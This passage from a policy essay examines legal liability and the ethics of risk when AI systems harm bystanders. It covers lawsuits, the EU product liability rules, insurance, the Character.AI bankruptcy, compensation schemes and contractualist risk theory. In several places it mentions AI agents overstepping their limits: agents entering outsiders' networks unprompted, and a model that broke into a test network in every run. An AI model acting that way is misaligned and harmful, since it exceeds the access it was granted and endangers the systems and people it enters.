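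The other defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from most claims over content that others provided. If a user posts a threat on a social network, the victim usually can't sue the network for publishing it. Developers have a weaker claim to this protection because a chatbot writes its own answers. Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court suggested in a 2023 hearing that AI-generated text might fall outside the law. Developers have a better case when a chatbot only repeats text from a website.

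### Has any developer been held liable?

No court was publicly known to have held a chatbot's developer liable for a death or physical injury by early December 2026. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* discusses such a ruling only as a possibility that could encourage more lawsuits. Garcia's case came furthest, but it ended in October without a ruling on fault, as Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

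Courts may soon give conflicting answers about who pays. Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel. Iowa's suit includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which could matter to outsiders whose systems such agents enter.

Smaller cases have gone both ways. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada, a deployer, to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot misinformed him about a discount. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters lost, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and OpenAI warns users about errors, although Walters wasn't part of the conversation and never saw the warning.

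The largest award for a bystander harmed by an automated system comes from outside frontier AI. In 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system drove through a junction in Florida while the driver was reaching for his phone. It killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside a parked car. In 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury assessed the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict. The case shows that a jury can hold the maker partly responsible even when the driver was plainly at fault, although a shooting is harder to trace to a product than a crash is.

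### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Anyone who suffers a covered injury can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

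The new directive also makes each of these easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. When a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. It can't exclude its liability by contract, and it can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third person also contributed to the damage. For people injured through someone else's use of AI, this last rule is much better than California's division of blame.

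The directive's limits matter most to the bystanders who appear most often in the incident records. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. A woman whose photograph Grok altered to undress her could claim only if the harm to her mental health was serious enough for a diagnosis and she could show that the product was defective. A grandmother who lost her savings to a scam that used a cloned voice could not claim for the money. Companies could not claim either, because only natural persons have rights under the directive.

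The directive's preamble also excludes information, so the text of an e-book is not a product. The EU's top court had already held in 2021 that bad health advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's dangerous answer is mere information or a sign of defective software. The second view seems better, because a developer tests and adjusts how its model answers, while a newspaper prints a column once. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December, so many claims will still come under the 1985 rules for a while.

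A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to deal with negligence claims under national law, which can include claims for discrimination or financial loss. If a victim had shown that a company broke a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Tran argues that both directives reflect a growing recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in gathering evidence. With the proposal withdrawn, bystanders whose losses the product rules don't cover still face that disadvantage.

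### American proposals in both directions

The SAFE AI Act, a draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would help a company whose network an AI agent entered without being told to. It would do less for the victims of a criminal who used a model, since the model would be doing what its user intended. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, goes further and would let people sue developers in federal court over defective AI systems. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

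Other bills would protect developers. *WIRED* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit frontier developers' liability for the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or the destruction of $1 billion of property. Under the bill as introduced, a developer that had published reports on safety, security and transparency could be held liable for such harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, not through ordinary carelessness.

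The Illinois bill has the threshold backwards, at least from a victim's point of view. The eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge would fall below it, so the liability shield would not apply. If an attack killed 200 people, their families would have a weaker claim than the families of the eight. Supporters can reply that no company could survive paying for a catastrophe and that published safety plans prevent more deaths than lawsuits do, but publishing a plan is much easier for a developer than following it.

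The RISE Act, a federal proposal from 2025, would protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools, provided the developer discloses how the model works and where it fails. This would give developers a good reason to be open, but it would also leave more of the blame with the workers described earlier, who may have had no time to check the tool's output.

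### User terms and insurance

Developers also limit their liability by contract. The terms that individual ChatGPT users accepted in 2025 capped OpenAI's total liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone who had paid $20 a month for the full year, the cap was $240. A court may refuse to apply the cap to a death or serious injury, and it can't bind a bystander who never agreed to it.

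The terms can still determine who ultimately pays a bystander. OpenAI's 2025 terms required business users to cover its costs if an outsider sued over their use of its services. If dangerous advice from a clinic's chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, harmed a patient's sister, she could sue OpenAI, which could then require the clinic to cover its costs. A clinic with three doctors probably couldn't negotiate better terms the way a large insurer could.

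The clinic's own insurance may not help. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Tran notes that major insurers are also piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors. Cover for small, measurable mistakes is therefore becoming available while general policies become less reliable.

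Insurers mainly fear that one flaw will hit all their customers at once. If an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year, it expects to pay $100 million. If the losses are independent, it will almost certainly pay between $70 million and $130 million. But if every firm uses the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The expected loss is the same, but a $10 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

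Developers may not have enough insurance to cover the claims against them. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. The lawyer for the Tumbler Ridge families has spoken of seeking more than $1 billion. If they won that amount and the policy paid out the full $300 million, OpenAI would still have to find at least $700 million elsewhere.

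### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quoted its chief executive, Colin Adams, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) reported that he cited legal costs and investors' worries about litigation in a sworn declaration, and told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

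Character.AI was losing money even before legal costs, so lawsuits alone did not destroy it. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never passed $5.3 million a month.

The company auctioned its assets on 1 December. Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's technology, along with certain of the company's legal claims, for $20 million. The court must approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*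 (2026) reports that the cash part of the larger bid was $24.7 million. The two sales would bring in at most about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before any award to injured users.

American bankruptcy law determines who gets that money. The first effect of a filing is the automatic stay, which pauses most lawsuits against the company, and later come the ranking of claims and the recovery of some earlier payments, as NAAG's *Bankruptcy 101*, a guide from the association of state attorneys general, sets out. The usual order is as follows:

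| Rank | Who is paid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lenders with security, from the assets pledged to them | A bank with a claim on equipment |
| 2 | Costs of the bankruptcy itself | Lawyers, bankers and bills since the filing |
| 3 | Claims with legal priority | Some unpaid wages and taxes |
| 4 | Ordinary creditors without security | Suppliers and injured people |
| 5 | Shareholders | Investors |

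An injured family therefore usually ranks alongside an unpaid software supplier. The second rank could be expensive here. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August and expects to complete the sales around 31 December. At that rate, it would lose about $21 million to $24 million between the filing and that date.

Every figure in this example is invented except the $44.7 million in cash. Suppose the first three ranks take $20 million of it, ordinary creditors are owed $40 million, and injured families win claims of $60 million. The ordinary creditors and the families, who share the fourth rank, would get about 25 cents on the dollar. A family owed $5 million would receive about $1.2 million.

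Under the company's plan, the families also couldn't pursue the new owner for old injuries. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". That makes the assets worth more to a buyer, which can help creditors, but earlier victims could collect only from the proceeds. However, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that such a sale by General Motors could not block claims from people the company had failed to notify about a dangerous ignition switch. A family that learns only next year how a chatbot treated its child might try the same argument.

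No one knows yet how much any family will get. The court papers that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October did not explain how the lawsuits would be treated, and there was no creditors' committee at the time of the filing. If Character.AI had already paid its share of the settlements with Garcia and other families, those families may be in a better position than people with later claims. Google can also pay, regardless of what happens to Character.AI, and the automatic stay does not normally protect a co-defendant.

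Much of the value had left Character.AI before any of these families could win a judgment. In August 2024, Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire its founders, and investors sold their shares as part of the deal. Garcia sued two months later. Nothing suggests the parties arranged this to avoid her claim. But the investors had been paid at a multibillion-dollar valuation, while later claimants must share what is left of about $45 million.

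### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if a court could award damages that exceed its assets and insurance. This affects safety before any harm happens, because the company has little financial reason to prevent losses it will never pay for.

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and the victims are certain to win in court. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a company with $10 billion in assets can pay at most that much, so its expected payment is $100 million. In general, a company with assets *A* and a chance *p* of causing harm *L* has an expected payment of *p* × min(*L*, *A*), where "min" means the smaller of the two.

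| Company's assets | Expected payment | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 100% |

Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million and cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. It saves society $900 million in expected harm, so it is well worth having. But the company with $10 billion would save only $90 million, so it would not buy the safeguard if it cared only about money. If victims could win in court only half the time, the company's saving would fall to $45 million.

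The largest developers could pay more. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars, so a $100 billion judgment would not exhaust it. A developer whose value rests on investors' hopes might be unable to pay, because its shares could collapse on the day of the disaster. Companies can also deliberately limit the assets that victims can claim. A commenter on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter, points out that oil shipping firms often put each tanker in its own company, so that anyone harmed by a spill can sue only the owner of one ship.

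The calculation shows that lawsuits give a company only a weak incentive to buy the safeguard, but other incentives could still persuade it to. Executives fear prison, disgrace and the deaths themselves, and a company that expects to earn billions for decades has a lot to lose from bankruptcy.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award high punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a much larger one. The company would then pay for the danger while it still had money. In the example above, $900 million of expected harm goes unpaid. If the same weakness also had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that did $1 million of damage, a punitive award of $9 billion after that accident, 9,000 times the damage done, would make up the difference. The US Supreme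 Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, so legislators would probably have to find another way to charge developers.

### Four ways to make the money available

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they still can't collect more than the developer has. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit. If the law required the company in the same example to buy $30 billion of cover, victims could recover up to $40 billion. A fair premium would be $300 million without the safeguard, at a 1% risk, and $30 million with it, at 0.1%. The safeguard would therefore save the company $270 million in premiums and $90 million in expected payments of its own. The total saving of $360 million is more than the safeguard's $300 million cost, so it would be worth buying.

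Insurance works only if the insurer can tell a good safeguard from a bad one and is willing to sell enough cover. An American nuclear plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which raises the total to around $16 billion. AI developers could make a similar promise. If five of them each pledged to pay $10 billion after any disaster, victims of a $100 billion harm would receive half of their losses instead of the tenth that one developer's $10 billion would cover. The careless developer would still pay only $10 billion, but the others would have a strong reason to complain about its safeguards. The nuclear scheme also limits the industry's liability, and Congress would have to decide what to do about losses above the limit.

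A compensation fund can pay people who don't know which company to sue. The American fund for vaccine injuries collects 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. It has paid more than $5 billion since 1988, without requiring proof of fault. A charge of $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would raise enough for 900 awards of $1 million each.

Raising the money would be easier than deciding who should receive it. The vaccine fund presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in the fund's table and appears within the time given there. Nobody could write such a table for suicide after using a chatbot, because so many people use chatbots that many who die by suicide will have used one recently for unrelated reasons. A fund might work better for sexual deepfakes, where the image is evidence of the harm. Taxpayers could provide the money instead,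 but Tran questions whether they should cover the risks of a private chatbot, since it does not clearly benefit everyone as vaccination does.

The fourth option is a tax. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that a tax can discourage harmful activity, redistribute the costs and gains of AI, and pay for regulators. In the United States, a tax is also easier to pass than other bills because it can get through the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. They suggest the revenue could fund a database of mental health incidents involving chatbots, which would fill one of the gaps in the records described earlier.

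A tax works best when the government can measure the harm or something close to it. Electricity use is easy to measure, and Faivre and Cen point to a power company in Ohio that told households to expect bills to rise by $27, partly because of data centres. Safeguard failures are much harder to tax. If two developers use the same amount of computing power and one has far better filters, a tax on computing charges both the same and gives neither a reason to improve its filters. Faivre and Cen consider privacy violations and discrimination poor candidates for a tax. They also warn that companies may move their computing abroad to avoid a tax, or that people it was not aimed at may end up paying it.

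| Remedy | Who pays | Must victims identify the developer? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The developer | Yes | The developer may run out of money |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to a limit | Yes | Insurers may not offer enough cover |
| Compensation fund | All contributing companies | No | Deciding which injuries AI caused |
| Tax | The companies taxed, and perhaps their customers | No, if the state pays victims | Rewarding better safeguards |

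The remedies can be combined. Strict liability with compulsory insurance suits injuries that victims can trace to one product, such as those caused when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network by itself. A fund makes more sense for people whose attacker used an unknown model. Governments would probably have to pay most of the cost of a catastrophe under any of these remedies.

### Is third-party harm overemphasised?

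In the discussion on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball accuses safety advocates of obsessing over harm to third parties while ordinary companies and their insurers wonder which risks they face today. He would rely much more on contracts between developers and their customers, and he argues that contracts "absolutely can help" with some harms to third parties. He also doubts that the threat of lawsuits makes companies much safer, and he cites empirical research to support this. He thinks judges and juries are poorly suited to deciding highly technical questions, and that lawyers would stretch any law on catastrophes to cover everyday accidents.

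Contracts can protect some bystanders who don't sign them. A hospital that buys AI software can require the supplier to meet a security standard, carry insurance and compensate patients after a breach. The hospital is a better negotiator than any single patient because it has lawyers and can refuse to buy.

But this works only if someone in the chain of contracts has a reason to protect bystanders. A critic in the same discussion replies that the terms companies agree to depend on who would have to pay without a contract. If the hospital were not liable to its patients, it would have less reason to demand protection for them. No contract connected OpenAI to the children in Tumbler Ridge. The critic adds that leaving the loss with the victim is also a policy choice, and that a developer can improve its safeguards much more easily than a stranger can protect herself.

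Ball accepts that contracts can't handle catastrophes or some other harms to outsiders, which he suspects are relatively rare. As a compromise, he suggests that developers who follow agreed industry standards should be largely protected from lawsuits. Under current American law, following such standards is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the developer negligent. The current rule seems better as long as the companies that write the standards also profit from weak ones. Ball's proposal would be much stronger if an independent body wrote and enforced the standards, because developers would know in advance what the law required.

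Ball is probably wrong to suspect that harm to bystanders is rare, since most of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people other than users. But he is right that lawsuits against developers would compensate only some of these people. Many of the cases involved impersonation by strangers using specialised tools, and suing frontier developers would do little for those victims.

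## When is it acceptable to put people at risk who gain nothing?

Courts, insurers and compensation funds compensate people after they are harmed, but the developer has to decide before a release whether exposing them to the risk is acceptable. Philosophers and legal scholars were debating such decisions long before chatbots existed.

Consider two policies that each cause ten expected deaths a year. Policy A exposes 10 million users, who all benefit from it, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Policy B exposes 1,000 people who don't benefit from it to a one-in-100 risk. Most people would find policy B much worse, but that could be because it concentrates the risk, because it puts the risk on people who don't benefit, or both.

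| Policy | Who bears the risk | Do they benefit? | Risk to each, per year | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million users | Yes | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |
| B | 1,000 bystanders | No | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| C | 10 million bystanders | No | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

Before any attack, releasing a frontier model looks most like policy C, because nobody knows which school or hospital a user will target.

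The concentration of risk can matter even when nobody's benefit is in question. Suppose a health service can save six lives by slightly lowering everyone's risk, or five by treating the 1,000 people in most danger. John (2014) discusses this conflict between saving more people and saving those most at risk in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, and finds both principles plausible.

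### Adding up costs and benefits

Standard risk analysis adds up the expected harm to everyone affected and compares the total with the benefits. Suppose policies A, B and C each give 10 million people a benefit worth $20 a year, or $200 million in all. The people who benefit also bear the risk under policy A, but other people bear it under B and C. An analyst who values each death at $10 million would put the cost of each policy's 10 expected deaths at $100 million, so all three would pass.

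The usual defence of this method is a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they pay nothing. Policy B passes because the winners could give each of the 1,000 people $100,000 for bearing a 1-in-100 chance of death and still keep half of their gains.

The method assumes that one person's gain can make up for another person's loss. That is easier to accept if gains and losses even out for each person over many decisions. Someone who loses from a new airport may gain from a new railway. But some people keep losing. A clinic that can't install patches quickly, for example, is worse off each time models get better at hacking.

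Expected totals are also more reliable for frequent events than for rare ones. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a region where compulsory seat belts would cut expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300. With so many separate accidents, about 100 more people really will survive each year. Hansson points out that a single decision about a rare disaster offers no such assurance, and no number of good decisions could make up for a nuclear war.

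Hansson's main objection to adding up risks is that it ignores who bears them. He describes a gas leak in a chemical factory, where the manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying. The manager could instead release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman gives the lower total, with 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to impose so high a risk on one person.

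The example is a good reason not to decide everything by the total alone. But it doesn't help much with policy C, because sparing the repairman means putting the risk on 10,000 neighbours who have nothing to do with the repair. Many people would also want to know whether the repairman had volunteered.

### A fair share in a risky system

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people, and looks for the conditions that override it. The right can't be absolute, because then anyone could forbid their neighbours to drive. He also can't require every risk to benefit the person who bears it, because a stranger's car journey puts other people at risk without benefiting them.

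He therefore accepts that people may exchange risks. For example, drivers endanger one another, but all gain from being allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect. Suppose you live near a factory whose product you never buy, and people who do buy it live near a distant factory whose product you use. You and they bear risks for each other's benefit.

An exchange can be unfair even when both sides gain. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other class lives in safety and comfort. He therefore adds a condition of justice, that a person's exposure must be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

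Policy A can meet that condition. Policy B almost certainly can't, because the 1,000 people would need to receive something worth a 1-in-100 chance of death each year. Whether Policy C meets it depends on what the bystanders get from the rest of the system.

The trouble is deciding how large the system is. If it includes all modern technology, nearly everyone alive gains from it, and a developer could justify almost any release. If it includes only ChatGPT, a farmer in Malawi who has never used it gains nothing. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail. Even so, it requires a developer to explain why this farmer may be put at risk, as well as show that the model does more good than harm overall.

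### Risks that run in one direction

In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the American legal scholar George Fletcher argued that victims should receive compensation when the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, any they imposed in return. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, but a pilot also endangers the families in the houses below, who do not endanger the pilot.

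Fletcher used the principle to explain some old cases. In England, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in a textile district full of mills and reservoirs, where each owner could have flooded the others. In Minnesota in 1910, a court agreed that a captain had been right to keep his ship tied to a dock during a storm, but still ordered the ship's owner to pay for $500 of damage to the dock.

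The Minnesota case shows that a person can act justifiably and still owe compensation. Fletcher's principle determines who pays, so it doesn't by itself forbid even policy B. It does require payment under policies B and C, because the bystanders impose no comparable risk on anybody. Fletcher contrasts this with a rule under which victims bear their own losses whenever the risk benefits society overall. Under that rule, the families of all ten people killed each year would get nothing.

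Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, objects that there is no principled way to tell which risks are of the same kind. A neighbour who keeps a wildcat and one who hangs heavy safes over the pavement both create a danger from above, but so does anyone who plays golf. Fletcher himself was unsure how to compare a driver with a cyclist. Hurd also argues that if the unfairness lies in the risk, people exposed to it should be compensated even if they are never harmed, which is not how injury law works.

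Her objection about comparing risks is serious in close cases, such as two companies whose AI agents could each damage the other's systems. It matters much less when one side poses far more risk than the other. The children at the school in Tumbler Ridge posed almost no risk to OpenAI, however one classifies risks.

### Judging the risk before or after the harm

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and their objections can't be added together. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs.

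Risk complicates this, because an objection to a small chance of death seems much weaker than an objection to dying. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains the two main answers with a case very close to policy C. Ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling debris.

Contractualists who judge a policy before any harm occurs discount each person's objection because that person is unlikely to be injured. They permit air travel because losing it would burden each traveller more than the tiny risk burdens anyone on the ground. Other contractualists judge the policy as if the expected harm had already happened. Somebody will almost certainly be hit, since with ten expected injuries the chance that nobody is hurt is about 1 in 22,000. On this view, air travel would be wrong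 because the injured person's full objection outweighs a traveller's convenience.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is the best-known defence of judging a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out the argument with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. It is therefore the better choice for each child, even though about 1,000 will die.

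That argument supports policy A, where the same people bear the risk and get the benefit. It can't support policy C, because the risk isn't in a bystander's own interest. Judging beforehand would still permit policy C, because each person who benefits would lose $20 without it, while each bystander's risk comes to about $10 at the values used above. Under policy B, each bystander's risk comes to $100,000, so her objection clearly prevails.

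Rüger objects that this approach makes the right answer depend too much on ignorance. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or cause the other 25 a lasting but fairly minor injury, and you must choose which. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, you should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of dying if you choose the killing, so judging beforehand favours it. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

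For AI, this could reward a developer for not finding out who is in danger. If it studied which hospitals ran software that its model could break into, it would turn a small risk to many patients into a large risk to some of them. Frick partly answers this by permitting ignorance only when learning more would impose an unjustifiable burden. A developer that could easily identify those hospitals would have no excuse for not doing so.

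Judging afterwards has the opposite weakness, because it would forbid much of ordinary life. Endörfer argues that compensation can solve this problem. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for a farmer's injury from falling debris. If he is sure to receive it, he no longer has a strong enough objection to air travel. But someone who judges beforehand and is neutral about risk would see no difference between promising that compensation and paying each of the ten million people 50 cents in advance. Endörfer rightly calls it callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that he has already had his 50 cents.

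Compensating victims afterwards works only if the money reaches them, which a bankrupt developer can't ensure. Money also can't fully compensate someone who has died. Judging deadly risks afterwards therefore remains close to banning them, which is a good reason not to rely on this approach alone.

| Approach | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
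| Hansson's fair system | Permitted if users get a fair share | Not permitted | Depends on what else bystanders gain |
| Fletcher's reciprocity | No payment if users endanger one another equally | Payment to victims | Payment to victims |
| Contractualism, judged before | Permitted | Not permitted | Permitted |
| Contractualism, judged after | Not permitted | Not permitted | Not permitted |

The approaches differ most on policy C, the one most like an AI release. Hansson's and Fletcher's conditions seem the most useful for that policy, because a developer could meet both by giving bystanders a fair share of the gains and compensating those it harms.

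### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed?

To apply these ideas to a real release, we first need to know who makes the decision, who benefits and who is exposed to the risk. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) sorts people into these three roles, and one person can have several. The next steps are to look for troubling combinations of roles and to weigh the risks and benefits for each individual.

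OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that broke into the Zero Energy test network in every run, shows how this works.

| Party | Decides on the release? | Benefits? | Exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Mainly to lawsuits and lost reputation |
| A company that uses the model to find its own security flaws | No, only on its own use | Yes | Yes |
| A clinic that doesn't use the model | No | Perhaps, through safer software | Yes |
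| The clinic's patients | No | Perhaps, through safer software | Yes |

It is troubling when one party decides and benefits while another bears most of the risk. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), who apply the three roles to AI, warn that this creates a moral hazard, where the decision-maker takes more risk because others will suffer the consequences. They also describe the reverse, in which Microsoft has promised to pay the legal costs if users of some of its AI tools face copyright claims. This moves a risk from its customers to the company that made the decision. A developer could make a similar promise to clinics that attackers target using its model.

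Douglas and colleagues are also concerned about power. Unlike a passenger in a self-driving taxi, a cyclist on the same street hasn't chosen to be involved, and apart from campaigning for a ban she can do little about how the company runs its cars. Philosophers call the company's power over her domination when no effective rules limit it. That power would be less arbitrary if the company had to follow rules that the cyclist knew about, or answer to her for its decisions.

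Fixing the distribution of power doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. If a regulator had approved GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would not have decided alone, but the clinic would still face the same attackers. We can use the three roles to work out who owes an explanation to whom, but not how much risk is too much.

### Do bystanders gain indirectly?

A developer could reply that bystanders do benefit, such as the clinic patients in Burkina Faso and everyone who installs Microsoft's fixes for Windows. This reply parallels Hansson's example of the two factories, and it is a good answer to anyone who assumes that non-users gain nothing.

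But the benefit has to reach the person at risk. Suppose a bystander under policy C bears a risk that costs her $10 a year and gains $12 from lower prices and safer software, while a typical user gains $500. The system works to her advantage by $2, but she can reasonably doubt that it is fair. Another bystander with the same risk may gain only $3, which leaves him $7 worse off regardless of what she gains.

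The benefit must also depend on the risk. Suppose stronger safeguards would cut her risk from $10 to $1 and her gain from $12 to $11. She would be $10 ahead instead of $2, so her $12 gain doesn't justify the weaker safeguards. Endörfer quotes the philosopher Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at lower risk.

### Doesn't everyone impose risks by driving?

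Drivers put strangers at risk every day, and few of us think they act wrongly. This shows that no society could forbid every risk to outsiders, but it doesn't follow that AI developers may impose whatever risk they like.

We accept the risks of driving partly because most adults can drive on the same terms. Even people who never drive depend on ambulances and deliveries. Drivers must also pass a test, obey speed limits and, in most countries, carry insurance that pays the people they injure. A developer that compares the risks of its AI to those of driving should be willing to accept similar conditions.

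A developer's mistake about one safeguard can expose people in every country at once, whereas a careless driver endangers the people on one road. If the safeguard fails in the same way everywhere, the harms may also occur at the same time.

### Does delay also have victims?

Delaying a useful model or withholding it from poorer countries can lead to deaths. Contractualists count the burden on people who would give up a benefit, and a patient who dies for lack of a diagnosis has as strong an objection as a bystander who dies in an attack.

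How much delay is justified depends on how long the model will be in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would save 20 lives and lead to five bystander deaths each month until a newer model replaces it in two years. More work on its safeguards would cut the bystander deaths to one a month but delay the release.

| Delay | Months in use | Lives saved | Bystander deaths | Net lives saved |
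|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 480 | 120 | 360 |
| 1 month | 23 | 460 | 23 | 437 |
| 6 months | 18 | 360 | 18 | 342 |

A delay saves lives overall if it lasts no more than about five months, after which it leads to more deaths than it prevents. The harm from delay is therefore a reason against endless caution, but it doesn't justify skipping a month of work that would prevent most of the deaths.

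In these totals, one patient saved offsets one bystander killed, which Hansson would reject. Many people also think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and they would accept a longer delay. A developer can often avoid part of the choice by releasing the model to hospitals first and to everyone else once the safeguards are ready. Much of what users lose during a delay is convenience, which is a far weaker reason than medical benefit to put a stranger's life at risk.

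### Limits for workers and the public

Regulators of dangerous industries have had to turn these arguments into numbers. In Britain, this began with nuclear power. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on the risks that workers and the public should have to tolerate. He also said public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk.

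Inspectors still use the approach in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which divides risks into three regions. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes these as unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as is reasonably practicable. In British law, this means the company must keep adding protection until the cost of adding more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

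A risk to workers becomes unacceptable at about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year. For members of the public who bear a risk for the sake of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Risks below about 1 in a million a year are broadly acceptable for both groups. The limit for the public is ten times stricter to take rough account of the fact that a worker is paid, has training and can in principle leave, while a neighbour has none of these advantages.

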